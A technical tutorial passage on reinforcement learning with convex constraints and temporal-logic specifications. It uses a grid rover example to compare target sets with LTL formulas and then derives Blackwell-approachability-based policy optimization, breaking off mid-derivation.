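# Reinforcement learning under convex constraints and temporal-logic specifications

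## Policies, expected measurements and temporal-logic formulas

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designer defines the reward as a single number at each step. Many practical requirements are hard to express this way. For example, a delivery robot should reach its destination and rarely collide with anything, and an inspection robot should check one site, then another, and then stay at its dock.

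Two families of methods address such requirements. In the first, the designer chooses several quantities to measure and a region in which their averages must lie. Earlier methods set a separate limit on each quantity. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) extended them to any convex region, roughly one without dents or holes, with an algorithm that draws on Blackwell's theorem on games with vector payoffs. In the second, the designer writes the requirement as a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) gave the first model-free algorithm of this kind, meaning one that learns from experience without first estimating how the environment behaves. The algorithm turns the formula into an automaton and rewards the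 agent for progress through it.

### A rover on a grid

Both families start from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an environment with a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. The agent does not know these probabilities. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), the agent has a simulator or a real machine that it can reset to the initial state and then move one step at a time.

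A small example is enough for most purposes: a rover starts in the top-left corner of a grid and has to reach a goal without hitting the rocks on some of the cells. The state is the rover's cell and the actions are moves. In the version in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), the shorter path runs past more rocks. Miryoosefi and colleagues used a small grid with the goal at the bottom right. A random action replaces the chosen one 5% of the time, so the rover sometimes crashes even when it chooses safe moves. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the rover reaches the goal, hits a rock or has taken 300 steps.

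A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability distribution over actions. The usual score for an episode is the discounted return: the sum of the rewards $r_t$, each multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. Since chance plays a part, the agent maximises the expected return,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; \pi\Big].$$

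Miryoosefi and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$ in their experiments, so a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

The rover receives a small negative reward at every step and zero when the episode ends. Under this reward alone, crashing into the nearest rock earns a higher total reward than driving to the goal, because the crash ends the episode sooner.

### Guessing the price of a crash

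The obvious fix, subtracting a penalty $w$ for each crash, requires tuning $w$. The designer knows the acceptable crash rate, say 0.2, but not which $w$ produces it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) points out that the right value depends on the unknown transition probabilities. The designer therefore guesses a value, trains, checks the crash rate and guesses again. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), this tuning can be as hard as the learning problem itself, even for an expert.

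Tessler and colleagues show that the same penalty weight can be too small for one robot and too large for another. They trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%, and tried several fixed penalty weights. At a weight of 0.1, the swimmer and the humanoid still exceeded the limit (32.8% and 28.5%). The same weight reduced the torque of the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, to about 14%, far lower than necessary, and its reward fell from 2,989.5 without a penalty to −0.4.

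Outside reinforcement learning, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, report a search that took seven training runs to find a penalty coefficient that made a neural network 50% sparse to within one percentage point. They accept penalties for soft preferences but object to using them for non-negotiable requirements. Lowering the coefficient relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning, whereas a change to a stated limit is visible to anyone.

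A suitable weight may not even exist. Suppose the rover has two routes. The short one has an expected return of −0.10 and a crash probability of 0.4, and the long one has an expected return of −0.20 and never crashes. If the crash probability can be at most 0.2, the best plan is to choose between them with a fair coin toss, which gives an expected return of −0.15 and a crash probability of exactly 0.2. With a crash penalty of weight $w$ instead of a limit, the short route scores higher for any $w$ below 0.25, and the rover crashes too often. Above 0.25, the long route scores higher, and the rover gives up reward for more safety than the designer required. At exactly 0.25 the routes tie, so the coin toss is optimal, but so is always taking the short route, and a learning algorithm may return either.

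An MDP with a single reward function always has a best policy that is deterministic, but under a constraint the best policy may have to randomise. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every reply to an opponent who plays uniformly at random earns the same, so a player cannot tell from the opponent's strategy alone that they should randomise too. In *ReLOAD* (2023), Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues call the belief that the right weights are enough to find the best policy the "scalarization fallacy". Even in a simple Mars-rover grid in *An Empirical Evaluation of Posterior Sampling for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the best unconstrained policy always goes up from the initial state, while the best policy under the safety constraint goes up or left at random.

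### Measurement vectors and target sets

The alternative is to keep the quantities apart. At each step $i$ the agent records a measurement vector $\mathbf{z}_i$, a list of numbers such as the reward, a 1 if the rover has just hit a rock (0 otherwise), and a 1 for the cell it is in. Miryoosefi and colleagues sum these with discounting and average over episodes, just as for the return:

$$\bar{\mathbf{z}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \mathbf{z}_i \;\Big|\; \pi\Big].$$

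The designer then names a target set $\mathcal{C}$ of acceptable vectors, and the task is to find a policy with $\bar{\mathbf{z}}(\pi)$ inside it. The set must be convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays within it. For the rover, Miryoosefi and colleagues required a return of at least −0.17 and a discounted crash probability of at most 0.2. In a further experiment, they also required the rover to spread out its visits, with the vector of visit frequencies within a distance of 0.12 of the uniform distribution over the rock-free cells in the upper-right triangle of the grid.

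A mixed policy is a probability distribution over policies. The agent draws one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The expected measurement vector of a mixed policy is the weighted average of its components' vectors, so the vectors that mixed policies can achieve form a convex set. The coin toss between the two routes is a mixed policy. It meets both numerical limits of the rover experiment, although neither route does so alone, because the short route crashes too often and the long one earns less than −0.17. Anyone who deploys a mixed policy should therefore expect some episodes to follow a component that breaks a limit on its own.

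Discounting applies to crashes as well as to rewards, so a crash at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the crash measurement. A policy that crashed in every episode, but never before step 161, would therefore satisfy the 0.2 limit on its own. A designer who cares about crashes at any time should measure them without discounting or set a limit that accounts for the length of the episode.

An older and narrower form of the same idea is the constrained MDP, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The book treats a single controller with several objectives, Routledge's description of it explains, such as low delay and high throughput. In a constrained MDP the agent maximises expected reward subject to linear limits on expected costs:

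$$\max_\pi V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_k(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; \pi\Big] \le d_k \quad \text{for } k = 1,\dots,n,$$

where $c_k$ is the $k$-th cost and $d_k$ its budget. "At most 0.2 crashes" fits this form directly. The requirement of near-uniform visits does not, since it bounds a distance and not a separate total for each cost. In the other direction, a method that only finds points in a target set can still maximise reward, by a binary search over the reward threshold.

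For a known model, the constrained MDP is a linear program whose variables are the discounted frequencies of each state and action. Some engineers prefer deterministic policies in deployed systems for accountability, but *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that checking whether any such policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

### Formulas over runs

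The second family uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, for requirements about the order of events. LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, the simplest true-or-false observations about a state. For the rover, these could be *rock*, *goal*, and *a* and *b* for two sites of scientific interest. A labelling function assigns to each cell the propositions that hold there, so a run of the rover becomes a sequence of labels. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that "linear" refers to the single sequence of time points over which a formula is true or false.

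Formulas combine propositions with "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "implies" ($\to$), and with operators for time:

| Operator | Rover formula | True of a run when |
|---|---|---|
| next, $\bigcirc$ | $\bigcirc \neg \mathit{rock}$ | the rover is not on a rock one step from now |
| until, $\mathcal{U}$ | $\neg \mathit{rock}\ \mathcal{U}\ \mathit{goal}$ | the rover reaches the goal and touches no rock before then |
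| eventually, $\Diamond$ | $\Diamond \mathit{goal}$ | the rover is at the goal now or at some later step |
| always, $\Box$ | $\Box \neg \mathit{rock}$ | the rover is never on a rock, now or later |

The only basic temporal operators are "next" and "until". The formula $\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}\,\varphi_2$ holds if $\varphi_2$ is true at some step $j$ and $\varphi_1$ is true at every step before $j$. "Eventually $\varphi$", written $\Diamond\varphi$, is short for $\mathit{true}\ \mathcal{U}\ \varphi$, and "always $\varphi$" is short for $\neg\Diamond\neg\varphi$.

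The expressive power comes from nesting operators. $\Diamond(a \wedge \Diamond b)$ means the rover visits *a* and, at that point or later, *b*. $\Box\Diamond a$ means it visits *a* infinitely often. The survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describes an office robot whose formula combines several such patterns. The robot must keep visiting two offices forever, stay out of the conference room during meetings, and visit the break room at least once.

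LTL formulas apply to infinite sequences, whereas the rover's episodes end. A simple convention closes the gap: the rover remains for ever in the last cell it reached. Hasanbeig and colleagues write this sort of permanence into their formulas. In their slippery grid world, where a move succeeds with probability 85% and otherwise leads to a random neighbouring cell, one task is

$$\Diamond t \;\wedge\; \Box(t \to \Box t) \;\wedge\; \Box(u \to \Box u),$$

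with $t$ for the target and $u$ for unsafe cells. Nothing in it directly forbids unsafe cells. But any visit to one must last for ever, any arrival at the target must last for ever too, and no cell is both. A run that reaches the target can therefore never have been unsafe, and never becomes so.

Because the environment is random, one policy can produce many different runs. The policy's satisfaction probability, $\Pr(\pi \models \varphi)$, is the probability that a run satisfies the formula $\varphi$, and the usual aim is to maximize it. Hasanbeig and colleagues say that a policy satisfies a formula if this probability is greater than zero. Under that definition, a rover's policy can satisfy a formula even if it fails in 99% of runs, so the probability is more informative than whether the policy satisfies the formula.

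Alur and colleagues give practical reasons for preferring a formula to a hand-made reward. A formula is closer to how people state a task, and a tester can check the trained policy against it independently of training. The formula is also available to the learning algorithm in advance, while the algorithm obtains rewards only by exploring.

### An average over runs, or a verdict on each run

A convex constraint limits an average over runs, whereas a temporal-logic formula is true or false of each run. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth. The mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, although every tenth episode costs four times the budget. If the state includes the running total and the formula requires that total always to be at most 25, then one run in ten violates the formula,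 and low costs in other runs cannot offset the violation.

Averages can also hide high costs in part of a run, because the usual constraint applies only from the initial state. Low costs early on can therefore offset high costs later, as *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) observes. For example, a robot's expected number of collisions, calculated from the start, may be within the limit, yet the robot may reach a crowded passage from which the expected number is unacceptable.

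A satisfaction probability, like an expected measurement, is an average over runs. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow LTL formulas, writes it as the expected value of an indicator that is 1 for a satisfying run and 0 for any other. A policy with a satisfaction probability of 0.8 still breaks the formula in one run out of five. If the only requirement is "never hit a rock", the two approaches are equivalent. A crash ends the episode, so it happens at most once, and without discounting the expected crash measurement is exactly one minus the satisfaction probability of $\Box\neg\mathit{rock}$. The approaches differ when a quantity builds up over a run, as cost does, or when order matters. For example, an undiscounted count of visits to *a* and *b* is the same whichever site the rover reached first.

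## Choosing between a target set and a formula

A designer usually starts from a requirement in plain words, and some requirements fit one form much better than the other. The table below lists five requirements for the rover, where $a$ and $b$ label sites A and B. Its crash measurement is undiscounted.

| Requirement | As a convex constraint | As an LTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| Crash in at most 20% of runs | expected crashes at most 0.2 | $\Box\neg\mathit{rock}$, plus a threshold of 0.8 on its satisfaction probability |
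| Never crash | expected crashes equal to 0 | $\Box\neg\mathit{rock}$ |
| Visit A and then B | only if the state records the visit to A | $\Diamond(a \wedge \Diamond b)$ |
| Patrol A and B forever | no exact form with discounted measurements | $\Box\Diamond a \wedge \Box\Diamond b$ |
| Spread visits evenly over the grid | visit frequencies within 0.12 of uniform | none |

### Where each form fails

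The 20% in the first requirement describes a collection of runs, so a formula that is true or false of one run cannot express it. The designer has to add it separately, as a threshold on the probability of satisfying the formula. Maximising that probability ignores the threshold. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no scoring of individual runs can express "at least this probability, and no preference beyond it". If a run scores higher than the others, making it more likely always raises the expected score. In the earlier example with two routes, a rover that maximises the probability of $\Box\neg\mathit{rock}$ always takes the long route, although the limit allows the short one half the time.

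A target set and a formula can express the same requirement to "never crash", but a rover that sometimes moves off course may have no policy that meets it. Miryoosefi and colleagues give one version of their algorithm that can report infeasibility and another that gets as close to the target set as possible. With a formula, maximising the probability of satisfying it also yields the safest policy available.

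A convex constraint cannot express "visit A and then B" because each measurement depends only on the current state and action. Suppose that in each episode a rover moves from the start to A or B, then to a junction, and then to A or B again. One rover tosses a coin at the start to choose between "A, then B" and "B, then A". Another tosses a coin at the start to choose its first site and again at the junction to choose its second. At every step the two rovers have the same probability of being at each site, so their expected visit counts are equal, with or without discounting. But the first rover visits A and then B in half of its episodes, and the second does so in a quarter.

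Adding one bit to the state solves the problem. The bit switches on when the rover reaches A, and the rover records a 1 the first time it reaches B with the bit on. The expected value of this measurement equals the probability of satisfying $\Diamond(a \wedge \Diamond b)$, so a lower limit on that probability is a linear constraint.

Even with memory, a minimum discounted count cannot express the patrol formula. With a discount factor of 0.99, all visits after step 1,000 together add at most 0.0043 to the count. A rover that patrols for 1,000 steps and then parks for good therefore scores almost as high as one that patrols forever. A rover that waits 1,000 steps and then patrols forever satisfies the formula but scores almost nothing. Any minimum low enough to admit the rover that starts late also admits the one that parks.

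The same obstacle affects reward machines, which are finite-state machines that assign rewards according to the history of a run. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, they have the expressive power of regular expressions and cannot express requirements on infinite sequences. Subramani and colleagues attribute the gap to continuity, because a tiny change to a policy changes its value under a reward machine only slightly but can make a satisfaction probability jump. For example, if a rover leaves its dock with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and then patrols forever, its satisfaction probability is 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$ and 0 at $\varepsilon = 0$.

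A minimum long-run share of time at each site is a closer substitute for the formula, but not equivalent. A patrol with ever longer gaps between visits can satisfy the formula even though its long-run share is zero. A policy can also average a 10% share across runs even if half of them stop patrolling and so violate the formula.

Conversely, a convex target set can require the rover to visit cells evenly, which a formula about a single run cannot express. Such a formula can require the run to enter every cell, $\Diamond c_1 \wedge \Diamond c_2 \wedge \dots$, but the rover crosses only some cells on its way to the goal, and its visits become even only across runs that take different routes. Even within one long run, a finite automaton cannot check that two counts stay equal as they grow. The convex constraint requires a longer measurement vector, which grew from 2 entries to 66 in the experiments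 of Miryoosefi and colleagues. They chose the distance of 0.12 so that a policy trained without the extra constraint would not meet it by accident.

Subramani and colleagues found similar gaps when they compared 17 ways of stating an objective. LTL, reward machines and long-run average reward can each express an ordering of policies that the other two cannot. LTL expresses degrees of success poorly. If three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment reach the goal after 10, 20 and 30 steps, no formula can give all three different ranks, because each policy scores 0 or 1. The comparison covers only policies that choose actions based on the current state alone, and it doesn't establish which of the more expressive forms an algorithm can optimise in practice.

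### Seven classes of formula

Formulas also differ in how much of a run an observer must see to know whether it satisfies them. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses a seven-class classification that Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli published in 1987. It applies a yes-or-no test to every prefix of the run (the run up to step 1, up to step 2, and so on). A guarantee formula requires at least one prefix to pass, and a safety formula requires every prefix to pass. A recurrence formula requires infinitely many passes, and a persistence formula allows only finitely many failures.

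| Class | Rover example | What an observer must see |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | $\neg\mathit{rock} \wedge \bigcirc\neg\mathit{rock}$: no rock in the first two states | a fixed number of states, here two |
| Guarantee | $\Diamond\mathit{goal}$: reach the goal | a finite prefix can prove it, but none can refute it |
| Safety | $\Box\neg\mathit{rock}$: never touch a rock | a finite prefix can refute it, but none can prove it |
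| Obligation: combinations of guarantee and safety | $\Diamond\mathit{goal} \wedge \Box\neg\mathit{rock}$ | here a crash refutes it, but no finite prefix proves it |
| Persistence | $\Diamond\Box\mathit{dock}$: from some step on, stay at the dock | the whole infinite run |
| Recurrence | $\Box\Diamond a$: keep returning to A | the whole infinite run |
| Reactivity: combinations of recurrence and persistence | $\Box\Diamond a \wedge \Diamond\Box\neg b$: keep returning to A and eventually stop visiting B | the whole infinite run |

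The classes are nested. Finitary formulas are exactly those that are both guarantee and safety formulas. Every obligation formula is also both a recurrence and a persistence formula, and reactivity covers all of LTL. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) calls a prefix "good" if it proves a formula whatever follows, and "bad" if it refutes a safety formula.

The class limits what a tester can learn from a finite run. If the tester watches the rover for 300 steps and sees it reach the goal or hit a rock, either event settles the matching formula, but those 300 steps can never settle $\Box\Diamond a$. Knowledge of the environment sometimes helps. If the rover falls into a crater with no way out, the tester knows that $\Diamond\mathit{goal}$ has failed, although the formula alone does not imply it. The class also determines whether a learning algorithm can offer a PAC guarantee,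 which means that it finds a nearly optimal policy after a stated number of samples.

### Finite runs and real-valued signals

If every run ends, the designer can use finite-trace LTL, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi introduced in 2013. It has the same syntax as LTL but applies to finite, nonempty sequences (*Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, 2023). Every formula is therefore either true or false when the episode ends. For example, a run that ends without a crash satisfies $\Box\neg\mathit{rock}$, and a run that ends without reaching the goal violates $\Diamond\mathit{goal}$.

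In finite episodes, however, the familiar symbols can change meaning. Nothing follows the last step, so $\Diamond a$ holds there only if the rover is at A. Both $\Box\Diamond a$ and $\Diamond\Box a$ therefore mean "the run ends at A". The patrol formula $\Box\Diamond a \wedge \Box\Diamond b$ would require the run to end at both sites at once, which is impossible. The designer should instead require a definite number of rounds.

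Writing exact durations in plain LTL is tedious. Yang and colleagues note that "$a$ holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms. Signal temporal logic (STL) puts time intervals on the operators and replaces true-or-false labels with inequalities on real-valued signals. Let $d$ be the rover's distance from the nearest rock and $g$ its distance from the goal, both in metres. The formula

$$\Box_{[0,60]}(d \ge 0.5) \;\wedge\; \Diamond_{[0,60]}(g \le 1)$$

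requires the rover to stay at least half a metre from every rock for 60 seconds and to come within a metre of the goal in that time.

STL also has a robustness score, which measures how far a run is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula. For $d \ge 0.5$ at one moment, the score is $d - 0.5$. "Always" takes the minimum score over its interval, "eventually" takes the maximum, and a conjunction takes the smaller of its two parts' scores. If the rover's closest approach to a rock is 0.7 metres and its closest approach to the goal is 0.4 metres, the score is $\min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.2$. A negative score means the run violates the formula.

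A reward based on the score depends on the history of the run, such as the closest approach so far, as well as the current state. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that adding past states to the current one supplies this history but becomes intractable for formulas over long periods, so they use an automaton with a clock as a more compact memory. They also maximise satisfaction probability rather than expected robustness, because a high average can hide frequent violations. For example, a policy that scores 2 in four runs out of ten and −0.1 in the other six averages 0.74 but violates the formula in six runs out of ten, while a policy that always scores 0.1 has a lower average and never violates it.

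During a run, part of the signal is still unknown, so a monitor can give only an interval that contains the final score. For a formula over a whole episode, this interval gives little information until the end. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) therefore recommends using formulas over short periods to detect events during training, and long ones only for evaluating complete episodes.

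### Formulas with unintended meanings

A formula can be syntactically correct and still permit runs that its author meant to exclude. The grid-world task of Hasanbeig and colleagues contains the clause $\Box(u \to \Box u)$, where $u$ marks unsafe cells. They explain it as avoiding the unsafe area because the robot would otherwise be trapped there. By itself, the clause only requires a run that enters an unsafe cell to stay in unsafe cells forever, so it permits such runs as well as those that never enter one. The formula $\Box\neg u$ directly prohibits entering unsafe cells.

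In the full task the demand to reach the target rules out any visit to the trap, so the two clauses yield the same satisfaction probability for every policy. The equivalence depends entirely on the rest of the formula, and the same paper contains a case where it breaks down. The formula for the game Pacman is

$$\Diamond[(f_1 \wedge \Diamond f_2) \vee (f_2 \wedge \Diamond f_1)] \wedge \Box(g \to \Box g),$$

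where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are two pieces of food and $g$ means that a ghost has caught Pacman. Nothing in it concerns what happens after the second piece of food. A run in which Pacman eats both pieces and a ghost then catches him satisfies the formula, whereas it would violate $\Box\neg g$. In the game this is harmless, because collecting the food wins. For a robot that has finished its deliveries and still has to drive home, it would matter.

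The trap clause would also make a monitor that checks it separately sound its alarm too late. The rover violates $\Box(u \to \Box u)$ only when it leaves an unsafe cell, whereas it violates $\Box\neg u$ as soon as it enters one. Hasanbeig and colleagues do use the direct form elsewhere, in a patrol task with the clause $\Box\neg C$ for a forbidden area $C$. However, if even the direct form is joined to a target by a conjunction, the whole formula is false once the target is out of reach, whatever the rover does. The formula then does not rank a safe failure above a dangerous one.

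Misplaced brackets are another source of error. Manganaris and colleagues want their office robot to stay out of the conference room during meetings and print the clause as $\Box C_{\mathrm{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C$. Under the usual convention, "always" applies only to $C_{\mathrm{busy}}$, so the clause means that if the room is busy at every step, the robot does not start in it. If the room is ever free, the clause is true even if the robot interrupts every meeting. The intended formula is $\Box(C_{\mathrm{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C)$.

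Such slips suggest that formulas are not easy to check by eye. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested researchers and learners in three written surveys and one talk-aloud study over two years, and found misconceptions about what LTL formulas mean. *STL* (2023), short for "Surprisingly Tricky Logic", concludes from experiments that people do not find temporal-logic specifications inherently interpretable, and that experts overestimate how interpretable these specifications are. A sensible precaution is to write down a few short runs that should pass and a few that should fail, and evaluate the formula on each. For example, testing the run "unsafe forever" exposes the trap clause.

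### Refining a specification automatically

Some specifications are correct but too coarse to learn from. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, December 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that narrows such specifications by analysing failed training. It works with SpectRL, a language for tasks of the form "reach this region while staying in that one". The designer can chain these tasks together or offer them as alternatives. AutoSpec turns the specification into a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are these tasks, and an existing algorithm learns a policy for each edge. If an edge's policy succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec samples runs and tries four procedures in order, starting with the one that changes the graph least. The first, SeqRefine, can adjust both the target and the safe region.

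| Procedure | Change | Problem in the test | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine, target | keeps only the part of the target within the convex hull of the states that successful runs reached | part of the goal region is a trap | 15% to 85% |
| SeqRefine, safe region | removes the area around recorded failures | a narrow, dangerous passage | 30% to 75% |
| AddRefine | adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs | a long route through several rooms | 20% to 90% |
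| PastRefine | keeps the starting states from which runs succeed | the goal is out of reach from some starts | 40% to 80% |
| OrRefine | adds a detour through another region of the graph | a blocked direct path | 0% on the direct path; the detour succeeds |

In randomly generated environments with 100 rooms, success rose from about 20% to about 60%, while computing time rose from roughly 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec needs some successful runs to analyse. A second learning algorithm spread its exploration over all edges at once and never succeeded on several of them, so AutoSpec could not refine those edges. Part of the PastRefine gain presumably comes from leaving out the hardest starting states, which does not help a robot that has to start from one of them.

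Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, so refinement cannot make the task easier by relaxing it. This guarantee does not fix a specification that was too permissive from the start, because a run that the designer would reject may satisfy both versions.

### Wrong and missing labels

A formula refers to the world only through state labels. Hasanbeig and colleagues assume that the robot knows the labels of neighbouring cells. This assumption is reasonable on a grid with a fixed map, but a robot that derives its labels from a camera will get some of them wrong.

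A permanent error in the map does the most damage. If the labelling function misses a patch of soft ground on the shortest path, every run across it counts as satisfying "never on soft ground", so the formula gives the learner no incentive to avoid the patch. If the function instead labels a clear cell in the only passage as a hazard, every policy has a satisfaction probability of zero, and the formula no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. If the labels include no proposition for soft ground, no formula can exclude it.

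Random detector errors accumulate over a run. Suppose a rock detector gives a false alarm in 0.1% of steps. Over 300 steps, about 26% of safe runs would appear to violate $\Box\neg\mathit{rock}$, and over an infinite run a false alarm is certain. Convex constraints depend on the same detector, but the error is easier to correct in an expected count. False alarms add 0.3 to the expected count over 300 steps, and a designer who knows the error rate can subtract that amount.

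## Turning a convex constraint into a sequence of reward problems

No fixed weighting of the measurements singles out a policy that has to randomise, so the algorithm of Miryoosefi and colleagues changes the weights each round. It trains a policy, checks which limits that policy breaks, raises the weights on the corresponding measurements and trains again. It then returns a mixture of all the policies it has trained. The guarantee that this mixture approaches the target set goes back to a 1956 theorem by David Blackwell.

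### Steering an average into a convex set

In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, Blackwell (1956) studied a repeated two-player game. In each round, a learner chooses an action $a$, an opponent chooses an action $b$, and the learner receives a vector $f(a,b)$. The learner tries to bring the running average of these vectors arbitrarily close to a convex set $S$, whatever the opponent does. The set $S$ is called approachable if the learner has a strategy that achieves this.

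When the payoff is a single number, repeating the game does not improve the payoff a player can guarantee. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, one fixed strategy, possibly randomised, already secures the best guarantee. With vector payoffs, repetition can help. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a small example in which the learner picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1, the opponent picks $y$, the payoff is $(x,y)$, and the target set is the diagonal $x=y$. A learner who saw $y$ in advance would copy it, but no single $x$ matches every $y$. Over many rounds, the learner can play the opponent's previous number, and after $T$ rounds the two running averages differ by at most $1/T$.

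Blackwell's theorem gives an exact test for approachability in terms of half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as all vectors $x$ with $u\cdot x \le c$ for a fixed direction $u$. A closed convex set $S$ is approachable if and only if for every direction $u$ the learner has an action $a$ such that

$$u\cdot f(a,b) \;\le\; \max_{s\in S}\, u\cdot s \qquad\text{for every action } b \text{ of the opponent.}$$

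In other words, the learner can keep the next payoff inside any half-space that contains $S$. Each direction $u$ gives a game with scalar payoff $u\cdot f(a,b)$, so the theorem replaces one vector problem with many scalar problems. In the diagonal example, playing 0 or playing 1 is enough, depending on the direction.

The theorem comes with a strategy. After $t$ rounds, let $\bar f_t$ be the average payoff and $p_t$ the point of $S$ closest to it. If the average lies outside $S$, the hyperplane through $p_t$ perpendicular to $u=\bar f_t-p_t$ separates the average from $S$, and the learner plays an action that keeps the next payoff on the same side as $S$. In the diagonal game, the learner plays 0 when its own average is the higher of the two and 1 when it is the lower.

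Kroer (2020), in *Lecture Note 4*, gives a short proof that the strategy works. Let $d_t$ be the distance from $\bar f_t$ to $S$. Because $p_t$ is a point of $S$, the new distance is at most the distance from the new average to $p_t$. Expanding the square gives

$$(t+1)^2 d_{t+1}^2 \;\le\; t^2 d_t^2 + \|f_{t+1}-p_t\|^2 + 2t\,(\bar f_t-p_t)\cdot(f_{t+1}-p_t).$$

The choice of action makes the last term zero or negative. If all payoffs and all points of $S$ have length at most 1, the middle term is at most 4. Summing over $T$ rounds gives $T^2d_T^2\le 4T$, so $d_T\le 2/\sqrt T$. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound $2L/\sqrt T$ for payoffs of length at most $L$. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes four times as many rounds.

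### The link with no-regret learning

Blackwell's strategy computes its direction by projecting the average onto $S$, but other ways of choosing directions work too. They come from online linear optimisation, where a learner repeatedly picks a point $\theta_t$ from a bounded convex set $K$ and then sees a cost vector $g_t$. Its regret is the difference between what it paid and what the best fixed point would have cost in hindsight:

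$$\mathrm{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^T g_t\cdot\theta_t \;-\; \min_{\theta\in K}\sum_{t=1}^T g_t\cdot\theta.$$

A no-regret algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so its average regret per round goes to zero. The standard example is online gradient descent, which moves $\theta_t$ a small step against the latest cost vector and projects the result back onto $K$. Its regret is at most $DG\sqrt T$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two points of $K$ and $G$ bounds the length of the cost vectors.

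Abernethy and colleagues prove that an algorithm for either problem can serve as an algorithm for the other. To approach a set, the no-regret learner picks the directions $\theta_t$, and the player answers each with an action that keeps $\theta_t\cdot f_t\le 0$. The learner then receives $-f_t$ as its cost vector, so in every round its own cost is at least zero. If the average payoff is still at distance $d$ from the set, one fixed direction would have cost $-Td$ in total. The regret is then at least $Td$, and since regret grows more slowly than $T$, the distance must shrink to zero. (The argument applies directly when the set is a cone, a restriction that a later step removes.)

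Conversely, an approachability strategy can minimise regret. Let each entry of the payoff vector be the player's regret for one action, meaning how much less the player would have lost by taking it. No regret then means that the average of this vector approaches the region where no entry is positive. Applying Blackwell's strategy to that region gives a rule called regret matching, which Kroer derives. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to its accumulated regret, ignoring actions whose accumulated regret is negative.

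*Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) investigates whether such conversions also preserve the exact speed of convergence. For reinforcement learning, the practical benefit is that any no-regret algorithm can set the weights.

### Distance to the target as a maximum over weights

Miryoosefi and colleagues call their algorithm ApproPO, for approachability-based policy optimization. It treats a whole policy $\pi$ as the action and the expected measurement vector $\bar{\mathbf z}(\pi)$ as the payoff. There is no opponent, because $\bar{\mathbf z}(\pi)$ already averages over the environment's randomness. Blackwell's condition then requires only that some mixed policy meet the constraint.

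The derivation starts with target sets that are convex cones. A convex cone contains the sum of any two of its points and every non-negative multiple of each. The rover's two limits, a return of at least −0.17 and a crash probability of at most 0.20, define a cone once the limits are subtracted. Let the excess vector be

$$\mathbf x=\big(-0.17-\text{return},\ \ \text{crash probability}-0.20\big).$$

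Its entries measure how far the policy breaks each limit. Both limits hold when neither entry is positive, so the target set $\mathcal C$ is the quadrant of vectors with no positive entry.

Each cone has a polar cone, which consists of the weight vectors that give no point of the cone a positive score:

$$\mathcal C^\circ=\{\lambda : \lambda\cdot \mathbf x\le 0\ \text{ for all } \mathbf x\in\mathcal C\}.$$

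For the rover, $\mathcal C^\circ$ contains the weight vectors with no negative entry. The distance from a point to the cone is the highest score that any polar weight vector of length at most 1 can give it:

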